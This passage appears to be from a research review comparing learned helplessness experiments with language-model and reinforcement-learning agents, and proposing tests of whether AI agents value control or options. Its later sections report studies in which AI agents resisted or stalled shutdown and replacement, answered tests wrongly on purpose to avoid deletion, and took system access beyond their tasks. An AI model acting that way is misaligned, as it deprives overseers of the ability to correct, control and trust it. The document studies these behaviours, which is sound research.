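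### Dogs that could stop a shock

In the best-known yoked experiment, Seligman and Maier (1967, *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*) strapped two groups of eight dogs into harnesses and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second, yoked group got shocks of matching length, but pressing their panels did nothing. A third group of eight dogs got no shocks.

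A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Jumping the barrier ended the shock, or prevented it if the dog jumped before it started.

| Earlier treatment | Dogs that failed to escape on at least 9 of 10 trials | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could end | 0 of 8 | 2.63 |
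| Yoked shocks | 6 of 8 | 7.25 |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.25 |

Five of the six yoked dogs that failed were still failing on every trial a week later. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did would end a shock. This effect became known as *learned helplessness*. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, two thirds never learned to escape and the rest escaped normally.

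They also gave a formal definition of control. A subject controls an outcome if it has some response for which

P(outcome | response) ≠ P(outcome | no response)

If the two probabilities are equal for every response, the subject has no control.

### The reversed explanation

In 2016 the same two psychologists reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged shock, and that what animals learn is that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, most of which comes from male rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. Shocks activate a group of serotonin cells in the brainstem, which makes the animal passive later. If the animal has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

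Two experiments support this account. When researchers silenced the prefrontal area in rats that had control, the rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later they were as passive as yoked rats. When researchers activated the same area in yoked rats, the rats later escaped well despite never having had control. A commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, questions whether the evidence is enough to support the reversal.

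Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but control didn't protect them. They seem to have learned the response as a habit, using a brain system that doesn't track whether the outcome depends on the action. When researchers inactivated that system, control protected the females too. A subject can therefore use control without registering that it has any, which complicates any test of whether it likes having control.

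### Why unlike partners bias the comparison

In 1964, three years before the dog experiment, the psychologist Russell Church published an objection to yoked designs. The two animals in a pair are different individuals. The one with control ends each shock at a moment that suits its own behaviour, while its partner gets the same shock whether or not the timing suits it.

Suppose half of all dogs would press the panel after 3 seconds of shock and the other half after 10. Suppose also that a shock harms a dog only if it lasts longer than that dog would have allowed. The shocks then never harm a dog with control. But in a quarter of pairs, a 3-second dog is yoked to a 10-second dog and gets shocks more than three times as long as it would have allowed. The yoked group will do worse later, even if no dog has learned anything about control. Testing more pairs won't fix this, because the fraction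 of such pairs stays at a quarter.

Seligman and Maier's 1967 procedure doesn't avoid this problem. On each trial, every yoked dog got the other group's average shock duration, although later accounts describe each yoked dog as matched with one partner. In the example, the average would be 6.5 seconds, which is too long for half of the yoked dogs. Seligman and Maier also discarded two dogs that failed to learn to press the panel, but the yoked group had no equivalent test.

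Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, explain how yoking can produce a difference even when neither animal learns. In their experiments, a rat with control got a shock to one leg whenever it hung low enough to touch a salt solution, and the shock made the leg jerk up. A yoked rat got its shocks at the same times, so if its leg dropped first, the leg stayed in the solution until the other rat's leg dropped too and both rats were shocked. The rat with control would therefore keep its leg up more of the time by reflex alone.

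To get around this, Grau and colleagues measured how long each lift lasted, because the reflex alone wouldn't lengthen it, and later tested all the rats under the same conditions. Rats that had controlled their shocks relearned the response somewhat faster than rats with no earlier shocks learned it, while yoked rats failed to learn it. The researchers had cut the rats' spinal cords, so this happened without input from the brain.

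Maier and Seligman argued in a footnote replying to Church that the objection concerns yoked animals used as a control group, whereas in helplessness experiments the yoked animals are the group of interest. But the bias in the example affects the difference between the groups, whichever one is the control.

### Agents that learn from a partner's experience

Software agents can start out identical. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modelled their experiment on a 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked around while its partner was carried along the same path. Their active agent played Atari games. A passive agent of the same design learned from the same data in the same order, but never acted during training.

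The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well. In a stricter version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a partly trained agent and learned from the games that agent then played. Its scores still fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that the active agent rarely took. A passive agent can overrate such an action and can't correct the error by trying it. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses similar pairs to study agents that practise inside a learned model of their world.

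These passive agents lacked control over their rewards, but they also learned from actions that weren't their own. An experiment that isolates control must let both partners act and make only one partner's rewards depend on its actions.

### Two copies play a button game

Schulz did this with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, training only part of the last four of its 28 layers. The copies played a two-turn text game, answering A or B on each turn, so there were four possible sequences of answers. The reward came only after the second turn.

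For the copy with control, answering B and then A ("BA") earned a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.9, and any other sequence earned it with a probability of 0.1. On each play, the yoked copy got the same reward as the copy with control, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 whenever they answered B first, to imitate the effort of pressing a panel. Schulz had already trained the model to answer BA in this game, so the rewards reinforced a rule it knew.

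Each copy went through 64 training updates of eight plays each. Every update also included the same practice on another game for all copies. Before the test, Schulz removed everything that could carry over except what the copies had learned in their weights:

- **The prompt:** it was empty of earlier plays, so no copy could read its own history.
- **The optimizer:** its running statistics, which affect how far each update moves the weights, went back to their starting values.
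- **The scale of the weights:** Schulz adjusted this without changing any answers, because scale alone can affect how fast a network learns.

In the test, the copies learned the same kind of game with the letters X and Y. Each copy learned the four sequences in separate runs of 32 updates each. Schulz measured performance as a copy's expected reward after costs, calculated exactly from its answer probabilities. A copy's gain was its average performance after the first update and at five later points, minus its performance before the test, so a head start didn't count as learning.

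In the first experiment, the copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their paired copies without control, where 100 points is a reward of 1. The difference was positive in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of such experiments. When the right answer was the same letter twice, the copies with control were slightly less likely to give it at first, but four updates later they were about 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to. Both groups were close to the maximum after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not how well they did in the end.

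The result also held in pairs from eight other starting models (3.02 points) and four versions of the larger Qwen3-1.7B (3.90 points).

### A benefit of control or harm from lacking it

The difference could mean that control helped the copies that had it or that lacking it harmed the others. To find out, Schulz compared both with copies that had practised only the other game and had learned nothing from rewards. Copies with control gained 3.81 points more than these, and yoked copies gained 0.56 more, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference therefore came mostly from control helping the copies that had it.

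This fits the revised explanation of helplessness better than the original one, but only loosely. Yoked dogs did much worse than dogs that had received no shocks, whereas yoked copies did no worse than copies that had received no rewards. Schulz suggests that the gain in the copies with control is a separate effect, and that nobody yet knows whether animals show it. Grau's rats with control learned faster than untreated rats, but they were relearning the same leg movement, so practice could explain their faster learning.

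Practice may also explain much of Schulz's result. The copies with control answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The yoked copies did so in only 634 and mostly learned to avoid the 0.2 cost by answering A first. Schulz therefore trained further copies, without the rewards, to reproduce the answers of the copies with control. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the copies that had learned nothing from rewards, or 88% of the benefit of control.

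### The same answers for both copies

The second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order. In each update, two of the eight plays were BA and two earned a reward. The copy with control was always rewarded for the two BA plays, while the other copy was rewarded for two plays drawn at random. No answer carried a penalty.

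The new task had three turns with three possible answers each, and a different prompt. The copies with control gained 8.67 percentage points more in their probability of giving the right sequence, and they were ahead in all 16 pairs. They began the test 2.92 points higher. The 8.67-point difference doesn't include that head start, but starting higher could have affected how fast they improved.

Neither copy chose its answers in this experiment, so "control" here means only that rewards depended on the answers, which a person would hardly call control.

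Using copies answers Church's objection. Two copies of a model respond identically at the start, so there is no equivalent of a 3-second dog yoked to a 10-second dog. After that, only the treatment and random draws can make them differ, and the draws don't systematically favour either copy. In the first experiment, the treatment soon made the copies behave differently, and the rewards then suited one copy's answers better than the other's. Holding the answers fixed also removed that difference.

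### What changed in the weights

Schulz also built a linear approximation of each copy from the first experiment. When a network's weights change slightly, its outputs change almost in proportion, and a matrix called the *Jacobian* contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The approximation combines a copy's starting answers with its Jacobian and can simulate the test without training the copy.

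Before the test, the stand-ins predicted that control would add between 3.08 and 5.39 points, depending on the sequence to learn. The actual gains ranged from 3.27 to 5.39 points. The predicted advantage almost vanished when both twins got the same Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, and it reversed when their Jacobians were swapped.

The advantage was therefore in how training changed the copies' answers, and a test of their current answers could miss it. This is useful for comparing agents, since two that behave alike may respond differently to further training. But the stand-in doesn't explain why rewards that follow answers would change the Jacobian in this way.

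### Control or steady pressure

The evidence so far comes from two small models playing toy games. Only part of their weights was trained, and they already knew the rewarded rule. Schulz also suggests that what matters may be training that consistently pushes the answers in one direction, whether or not rewards depend on those answers.

The second experiment can't rule this out. Each play's reward counts relative to the average of the other seven. A rewarded play therefore scores 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and an unrewarded one scores 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. In the copy with control, the two BA plays always score 6/7, so every update pushes BA up. In its twin, each play has a one in four chance of a reward, and its average score is

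¼ × 6/7 − ¾ × 2/7 = 0

One copy gets a steady push towards BA, while the other gets pushes that cancel out over time. The *Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* describes a related problem with yoked animals. Yoking matches how often the two animals are rewarded, but no particular response consistently goes unrewarded for the yoked animal.

A third kind of copy could help separate the two explanations. It would train directly towards BA, with updates of about the same size but no rewards. If it later learned as fast as the copies with control, a steady push would be enough to explain their speed. The copies that reproduced answers in the first experiment suggest that it might learn almost as fast.

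*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out three requirements for an AI experiment to count as evidence about a human psychological process. The agent's history has to make it differ from an otherwise identical copy without that history. The experiment has to rule out other explanations, especially that a language model is extrapolating from what people have written. The results have to fit one theory of the human process better than its rivals. None of the 43 studies reviewed in the paper, including Schulz's own, met all three requirements.

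For Schulz's experiment, they recommend adding a *told copy*, which reads a description of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy also learned faster, the training wouldn't have been necessary for the effect. That result seems unlikely, because people have written little about how fast a network's weights adapt, but the check is easy to run.

### A choice between control and a recording

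None of these experiments shows whether the subject wants control. The dogs, rats and copies couldn't choose their condition, and control can help a subject learn without the subject preferring it. In Grau's rats, for example, control improved later learning in a spinal cord that was cut off from the brain.

The missing experiment would let the agent choose between a *contingent room*, where rewards depend on its answers, and a *replay room*, where it gets the same rewards whatever it answers. It could use Schulz's button game without the 0.2 cost. The cost would give the agent a good reason to choose the replay room, where it could save 0.2 per play by answering A first, as the yoked copies did.

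1. The agent learns the game until it reliably answers BA.
2. It then visits both rooms equally often, for ten plays at a time. It chooses its own answers on eight plays. On the other two, at random points in the visit, the program makes it give a different answer.
3. In the contingent room, BA pays 1 with a probability of 0.9 and anything else pays 1 with a probability of 0.1.
4. In the replay room, the program sends a copy of the agent through the contingent room and pays the agent the copy's ten rewards in shuffled order.
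5. The experimenter freezes the agent's weights and lets it choose a room.

The compulsory wrong answers let the agent discover the difference between the rooms. An agent that always answered BA would win nine times in ten in both, and would never learn that other answers fail in only one of them. The shuffling is needed because the copy also has to give two wrong answers. If the replayed losses fell on the same plays as those answers, the answers would seem to cause the losses in the replay room too.

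Both rooms pay the same in total:

| Expected reward per visit | Contingent room | Replay room |
|---|---|---|
| Eight free plays | 7.20 | 5.92 |
| Two compulsory wrong answers | 0.20 | 1.48 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.40 |

An agent that cares only about reward should therefore be indifferent between the two rooms. The experimenter can raise the reward in the replay room to find out how much the agent will give up for control. To check the method, the experimenter can test the planner described earlier, which gets an extra 0.1 per bit of empowerment. Each free play in the contingent room gives it 0.53 bits of influence over the reward, so it should give up about 0.42 in reward per visit.

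Several errors that can look like a taste for choice would push an agent the other way here:

- **Maximization bias:** all four sequences are equally good in the replay room, so after 25 tries of each, a Q-learning agent would overrate a free play there by about 0.09, and hardly at all in the contingent room.
- **Entropy bonus:** an agent with this bonus can act randomly in the replay room without losing reward.
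- **Uneven learning:** with learning rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, an agent would value a visit to the replay room at 8.95 and one to the contingent room at 8.21.

None of the three could explain a preference for the contingent room, although each could hide one.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the agent may prefer the contingent room because its rewards are more predictable there. It can tell from its own answer whether a reward is likely. To test this, a second replay room could show a light before each play to indicate whether the copy had answered BA. The agent could then predict its rewards equally well in both rooms but influence them only in the contingent one. If it still gave up reward for the contingent room, predictability wouldn't explain that preference.

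The agent must also have no further tasks to learn. Schulz's results suggest that rewards that depend on an agent's answers can speed up later learning, so an agent trained on many tasks in a row would have an instrumental reason to prefer them.

A small language model could choose a room in an extra turn before the game, with meaningless names for the rooms, as suggested for the reversible routes. The experimenter can read the probability of each name from the model's output, as Schulz did with the answers, and average over both orders of listing the names. To check that the model understands the choice, the experimenter can test whether it switches rooms when the other one clearly gives more reward.

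Schulz's twins would be good subjects for this experiment, because they differ only in whether they have had control before. The new game should have a different winning sequence, so that neither twin has already practised it. One twin may still play better, but both rooms will reward that twin equally because its recordings come from a copy of itself. If only the twins that had control before prefer the contingent room, the preference probably comes from that training. If both kinds of twin prefer it, the experimenter should test the starting model, which may already have had the preference.

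## Agents that go on collecting keys they no longer need

Training can leave an agent pursuing something that was useful only for getting something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up keys by walking into them and uses up one key to open each chest. Opening a chest earns a reward, but picking up a key doesn't. A key is a simple kind of option because it lets the agent open whichever chest it reaches next.

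The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests now and then. This worked well in training, where chests were plentiful. Keys may also have been easier to learn about, since the agent got them more often than rewards.

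The agent may have been attracted to the sight of keys more than to having them. The game shows collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. Animals do something similar, called *sign-tracking*. According to *The amygdala*, an animal that has learned that a cue predicts food may approach the cue itself.

The experiment also doesn't show how much reward the agent would give up for spare keys. Collecting them only delayed the last chest. At the training discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 20-step detour reduces that chest's value by about 2%.

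### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, compared agents with different training histories in a game. The agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Shields only protected against monsters, so they were worthless once all the monsters were gone.

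Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always still around, and others trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps. All of them then played 200-step episodes. Once the monsters had gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which runs into some by accident. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples. Their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

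An agent may need a lot of experience with useless options before it stops collecting them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game with two kinds of maze, one with 3 keys and 10 chests and the other with 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents still collected too many keys unless about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests.

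Agents can go on collecting keys they no longer need because training rarely finds a perfect policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and mazes with spare keys make up 1% of training. An agent that fails in all of these mazes lowers its average score by at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce such an agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training agents more often on mazes where they had high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so it trains on more of those mazes. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, prevented the problem even when only one training maze in 100,000 originally had spare keys. But when the same method estimated the best possible score from the highest score so far,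 it did worse than ordinary training. High scores were hard to reach by chance with only three chests, so the estimates were too low.

An agent in a free-choice experiment may therefore seek options out of a habit left over from training, even if options were sometimes useless there.

### A key that opens nothing

A language model can be drawn to a key that has never been useful in its current game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal in mazes drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In mazes with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off a shortest path, 75% were towards the key.

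The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of the model's moves were off a shortest path, and a random wrong turn will often lead towards the key.

Another set of mazes came close to an equal-payoff test. Two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, but it may have taken that path more often even without the key. The best comparison would be how often it took the same path in matching mazes with no key, which the main results don't include. The model also reached the goal less often when there was a key (71% against 76%), though with about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

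Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. An experimenter could test this by giving the key a meaningless name. The prompt also explained what the key and door symbols meant, so the model may sometimes have thought it would need the key. Telling the model that the key does nothing would help rule out this explanation.

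### Cues that become rewards

Animals will also work for a cue, such as a light, because it used to come before a reward like food. Such a cue is called a *conditioned reinforcer*. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the standard experiment. Rats first learn that a light predicts food. They then get a lever that turns on the light but gives no food, and they press it repeatedly. To check that the rats aren't just pressing levers at random, the experimenter can add a second lever that does nothing.

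The rats might only be pressing because they still expect food. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by pairing the food, sugar water, with a drug that made the rats ill, so that they no longer valued the food. The rats still worked for the light. Rigoli concludes that the light had become an end in itself, though other experiments suggest that part of a cue's value depends on the food.

A rat can't already have a habit of pressing the new lever, so if it learns to press the lever for the light, the light must have some value to the rat.

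Many reinforcement learning agents can acquire this kind of value because of the way they learn. After each step, the agent calculates a prediction error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward, γ is the discount rate, and *V* is the value estimate for the old state *s* and the new state *s*′. If δ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose γ is 1, and the agent values being without a key at 0.2 and having one at 0.8. Picking up a key then gives δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although the reward is zero. Any new action that produced a key would be strengthened in the same way, until the agent learned that extra keys led to nothing.

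Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement evolved because it simplifies planning. A chess player can't work out every line of play to the end, so it helps to aim for positions that usually lead to a win. The same shortcut could lead an agent to value options in general, if having more of them usually led to better outcomes.

### Could animals have learned to like choosing?

If animals have learned that having a choice usually gets them something better, a free-choice stage could itself be a conditioned reinforcer. They might then keep preferring it when both sides give the same reward.

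Experience can change people's preference for choosing. In *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez (2011) had people play a game in which they either picked three numbers from eight or chose the order of three numbers that a computer had picked. At first, nobody consistently preferred to pick their own numbers. After a period in which doing so earned more, people preferred it, and five of them kept a strong preference after the difference in rewards ended.

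*Shifting preferences for choice‐making opportunities through histories of differential reinforcer quality* (Drifke, Tiger and Gifford, 2018) reports a similar experiment with five preschool children. The children experienced situations with and without a choice, one of which led to better or larger rewards. Their preferences shifted in line with this experience, even when the rewards in the test were equal.

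*Choice versus no choice* (Kim, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 experiments that measured such preferences. Of 131 participants, 103 preferred having a choice, 8 preferred not having one, and 20 had no preference. Some of the 103 may have been trained to prefer having a choice. The review counts at least four people in each of two experiments by Karsina and colleagues as preferring choice, although nobody in the experiment described above did so at the start.

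These results show that experience can change a preference for choice, but not that experience created it. People can be born liking sweet drinks and still learn to like bitter ones. The preferences of Ono's pigeons also shifted with recent experience, but that doesn't settle whether experience created them.

If the preference for choosing is learned, it should fade when choosing no longer brings a benefit. It didn't fade in the experiment with fractal images, but one session may be too short to undo what was learned over a lifetime.

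A better test would be to raise animals where having a choice never improves the outcome. The preference would probably be inborn if these animals still chose two keys over one in their first test, and probably learned if only normally raised animals did.

### Measuring how fast the habit fades

It is much easier to control an AI agent's upbringing. The experimenter can extend the earlier comparison of agents from different training worlds by measuring how fast a habit fades. Three groups would be enough:

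| Group | Training world | Average benefit of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice helps | Each open button pays a new random amount between 0 and 1, which the agent sees before pressing | 0.17 |
| Choice does nothing | Every open button pays 0.5 | 0 |
| Choice hurts | Every open button pays 0.5, but entering the free-choice side costs 0.17 | −0.17 |

The free-choice side has two open buttons. The forced-choice side has one open button and one locked one. Both work, as before, so that an entropy bonus favours neither side. The colours and positions have to change often during training, or the agents may learn to prefer blue doors instead of learning to prefer having a choice.

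All three groups then move to a new world with new colours, where every open button gives a reward of 0.5 and entry is free. The experimenter measures each agent's price of choice on arrival and at regular intervals as it learns, testing a frozen copy of the agent each time.

If option-seeking is only a leftover from training, all the agents should eventually give up almost no reward to enter the free-choice side. If they have some other reason to prefer choice, the amounts they give up should settle at a similar level above zero. For calibration, a learning agent with a built-in bonus of 0.1 for entering the free-choice side should eventually give up 0.1, whatever its history.

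A simple learner should lose the habit quickly. Under the rule given earlier for slot machines, which Rigoli uses for conditioned cues, the learner corrects a fixed fraction of its error at each visit. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that overvalues the free-choice side by 0.17 will overvalue it by less than 0.01 after 27 visits.

An aversion to choice could last much longer than a preference for it that started out equally strong, because an agent that avoids the free-choice side never finds out that this side has improved. This test therefore needs compulsory visits to both sides too.

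Some agents may keep a habit indefinitely because it costs them nothing. PPO, the algorithm that trained the key-collecting agent, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest algorithms of this kind, the average change in the preference for free choice is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*(free) − *R*(forced))

where *p* is the probability of taking the free-choice option. If the two rewards are equal, the average change is zero, and an agent that arrives taking the free-choice option 90% of the time has no reason to change. To see whether the habit fades, the experimenter has to make the free-choice side pay slightly less. Halving the difference in pay doubles the time the agent needs to unlearn the habit, so every group must face the same difference.

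The experimenter should also compare several lengths of training, because more practice doesn't always make a habit more rigid. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats to press a lever for food for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let some of them eat their fill of that food before a test without rewards. Eating beforehand reduced pressing only in the rats trained for 8 days.

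A habit that has faded may also come back. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice stopped responding after about 8 sessions without a reward. Three procedures then revived the response, adding about 7 to 10 responses out of a possible 30. Rigoli notes that a response to a cue can also return when the animal meets the cue in a different place. After an agent's preference for choice has faded, the experimenter should test it in another new world. If the preference returns, the agent may have learned only that choice was useless in the previous world.

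An agent that has found choice useful in nearly every world can reasonably expect it to be useful in the next. Its early preference for choice would then be an instrumental strategy based on a mistaken forecast. With a language model, the experimenter can test this by explaining that all the buttons give the same reward. If the model understands and believes this, a preference based on a forecast should disappear at once, but one based on habit or an association learned from text might not.

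For a language model, the three histories could also be records of past trials in the prompt. Experimenters could then add equal-reward trials to the end and count how many it takes for the preference to fade. The model may already have a preference from its original training, so the group for which choice made no difference would serve as a baseline.

### Does a lasting habit count as a value?

If agents trained in a world where choice helps still prefer it long after it has stopped helping, there is a good case for calling that preference a value. They are seeking options that bring them nothing else, which is what intrinsic valuation means in the behavioural sense. The preference can be a value even if it began as a means to reward. People like sweet food because it helped their ancestors survive, and they still like it for its own sake. A designer who wants to predict an agent's behaviour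 also needs to know what it will give up reward for, however that tendency arose.

A habit can be too rigid to count as a goal. For example, an agent that turns towards every key it sees might do nothing to get a key that is out of sight. Shah and colleagues, however, attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour fits that goal well, and they say explicitly that this doesn't require a "desire" to pursue it.

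The agent's value estimates may not show why it keeps collecting keys, because they can disagree with its behaviour. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through every time, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated value had learned to give high values near the wall.

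*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example of how the distinction between means and ends can have serious consequences. An agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. On each step it has a small chance of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward but sends it back to the waiting state.

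Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1% per step. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal, so it earns (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent values the stepping stone at 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. By that valuation, staying there earns 1 per step, and moving on earns (100 + 1)/102 ≈ 0.99. So the agent stays there forever and actually gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

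In this example the reward function is wrong, which is different from an agent acquiring a habit under a correct one. Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards learned from human choices, since people often choose things for what they lead to. But an agent that had come to value options for themselves could behave the same way, holding on to an option that is only useful once spent. They also describe an agent whose task is to shut down. If it gets some reward for each step towards shutdown, it may keep running to collect more of it.

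Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of a value, because a habit that doesn't reduce the agent's reward may never fade. The evidence is stronger if the agent keeps giving up reward for options long after they have become useless. The experimenter can then adapt the new-lever test used with rats, giving the agent one unfamiliar action that produces a spare key and another that does nothing. If the agent learns to prefer the action that produces the key, even though keys have long been useless to it, a fixed habit of walking towards keys can't explain that preference.

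## A test for AI agents assembled from these designs

Researchers already test whether AI agents take access they don't need or resist being shut down. But these tests don't hold payoffs equal, so an agent may do either just because doing so helps it complete the task.

### What current tests leave open

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven language models look after a simulated Linux computer. In each run, a model did ten tasks in one conversation, such as configuring a service. The prompt included a threat to terminate the model if fewer than 70% of its tests passed, a promise to review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each model did ten runs with each of these four kinds of prompt, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

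Another model judged whether the agent had gone beyond its task to gain power, for example by giving itself lasting access. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. Corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases. Gemini often started tasks that nobody had assigned yet, guessing from their names what they required. Azarm and colleagues attributed some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination.

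The threat of termination didn't seem to increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when the prompt contained only the threat and 14 of 700 when it contained neither addition, but with so few flagged, the difference could easily be due to chance.

To check the judge, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. It can recognize blatant cases, but nobody knows how weak a tendency it can detect. Extra power also looked useful but wasn't necessary in the tasks, so an agent may have taken it only to do the task well.

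In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents decisions about their own future. A simulated person raised a problem whose solution required the agent, for example, to shut down or hand its work to a replacement, then left the decision to the agent. Agents objected to, stalled or blocked the change in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, which covered 15 models and 142 scenarios. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

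In 12 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues lowered one pressure at a time. The agent resisted and the change never happened in 24% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced restriction instead. By contrast, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of rule-breaking shortcuts, found that making the shortcut more useful had more effect than raising the stakes or mentioning the agent's survival.

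Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be harmed by a decision. Agents gave deliberately wrong answers on a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. But a coding agent asked to uninstall itself resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove them (64% against 51%).

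These pairs show that agents sometimes resist a change because it affects them, and sometimes because it affects people. They don't show whether an agent that protects itself values continuing to run in itself, or only because it needs to keep running to reach its other goals, as may be the case in the points game with threats of deletion. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a situation in which continuing to run doesn't help the agent reach its other goals.

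In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. They concluded that the evidence was not yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the design of the scenarios. In one of the two studies they assessed on this point, a harmful act was the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it had. Their search ended in August 2025, so it didn't cover *SysAdmin* or *SURVIVAL*. The paired scenarios meet part of their objection, because the model faces the same decision in both scenarios of a pair.

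### A lesson from chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

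Nobody had stated a null hypothesis, such as that the apes signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that credits models with intentions. They suggest that a model wavering between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown instruction may be no different from one told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same kind of conflict in a harmless story.

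Later work has accepted much of this. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that the field needs more hypotheses and more realism, and that it should separate what models can do from what they tend to do. It still considers the behaviours found so far a real concern. Some research can arguably use looser standards. If a developer says that a model always follows its rules, one clear failure disproves the claim without a control group. But a free-choice experiment needs controls because it measures what an agent tends to do, and almost any tendency can appear if the prompt encourages it.

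### A protocol in six steps

The proposed protocol below uses the same apparatus for most steps, so that the amounts an agent gives up in different steps can be compared.

```
Start
├── free-choice door   → two buttons → lamp above the button pressed → reward r
└── forced-choice door → two buttons → lamp above the marked button  → reward r + x
```

This is the earlier test with two levers and two lamps on each side, plus a mark on one button behind each door. Behind the forced-choice door, the mark shows which lamp will light. Behind the free-choice door, it means nothing and is there only to make the two sides look alike. As before, the lamps never affect reward. The extra reward *x* is zero until the fourth step.

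1. **Calibration agents.** The experimenter first runs the test on agents whose valuation of choice is known.
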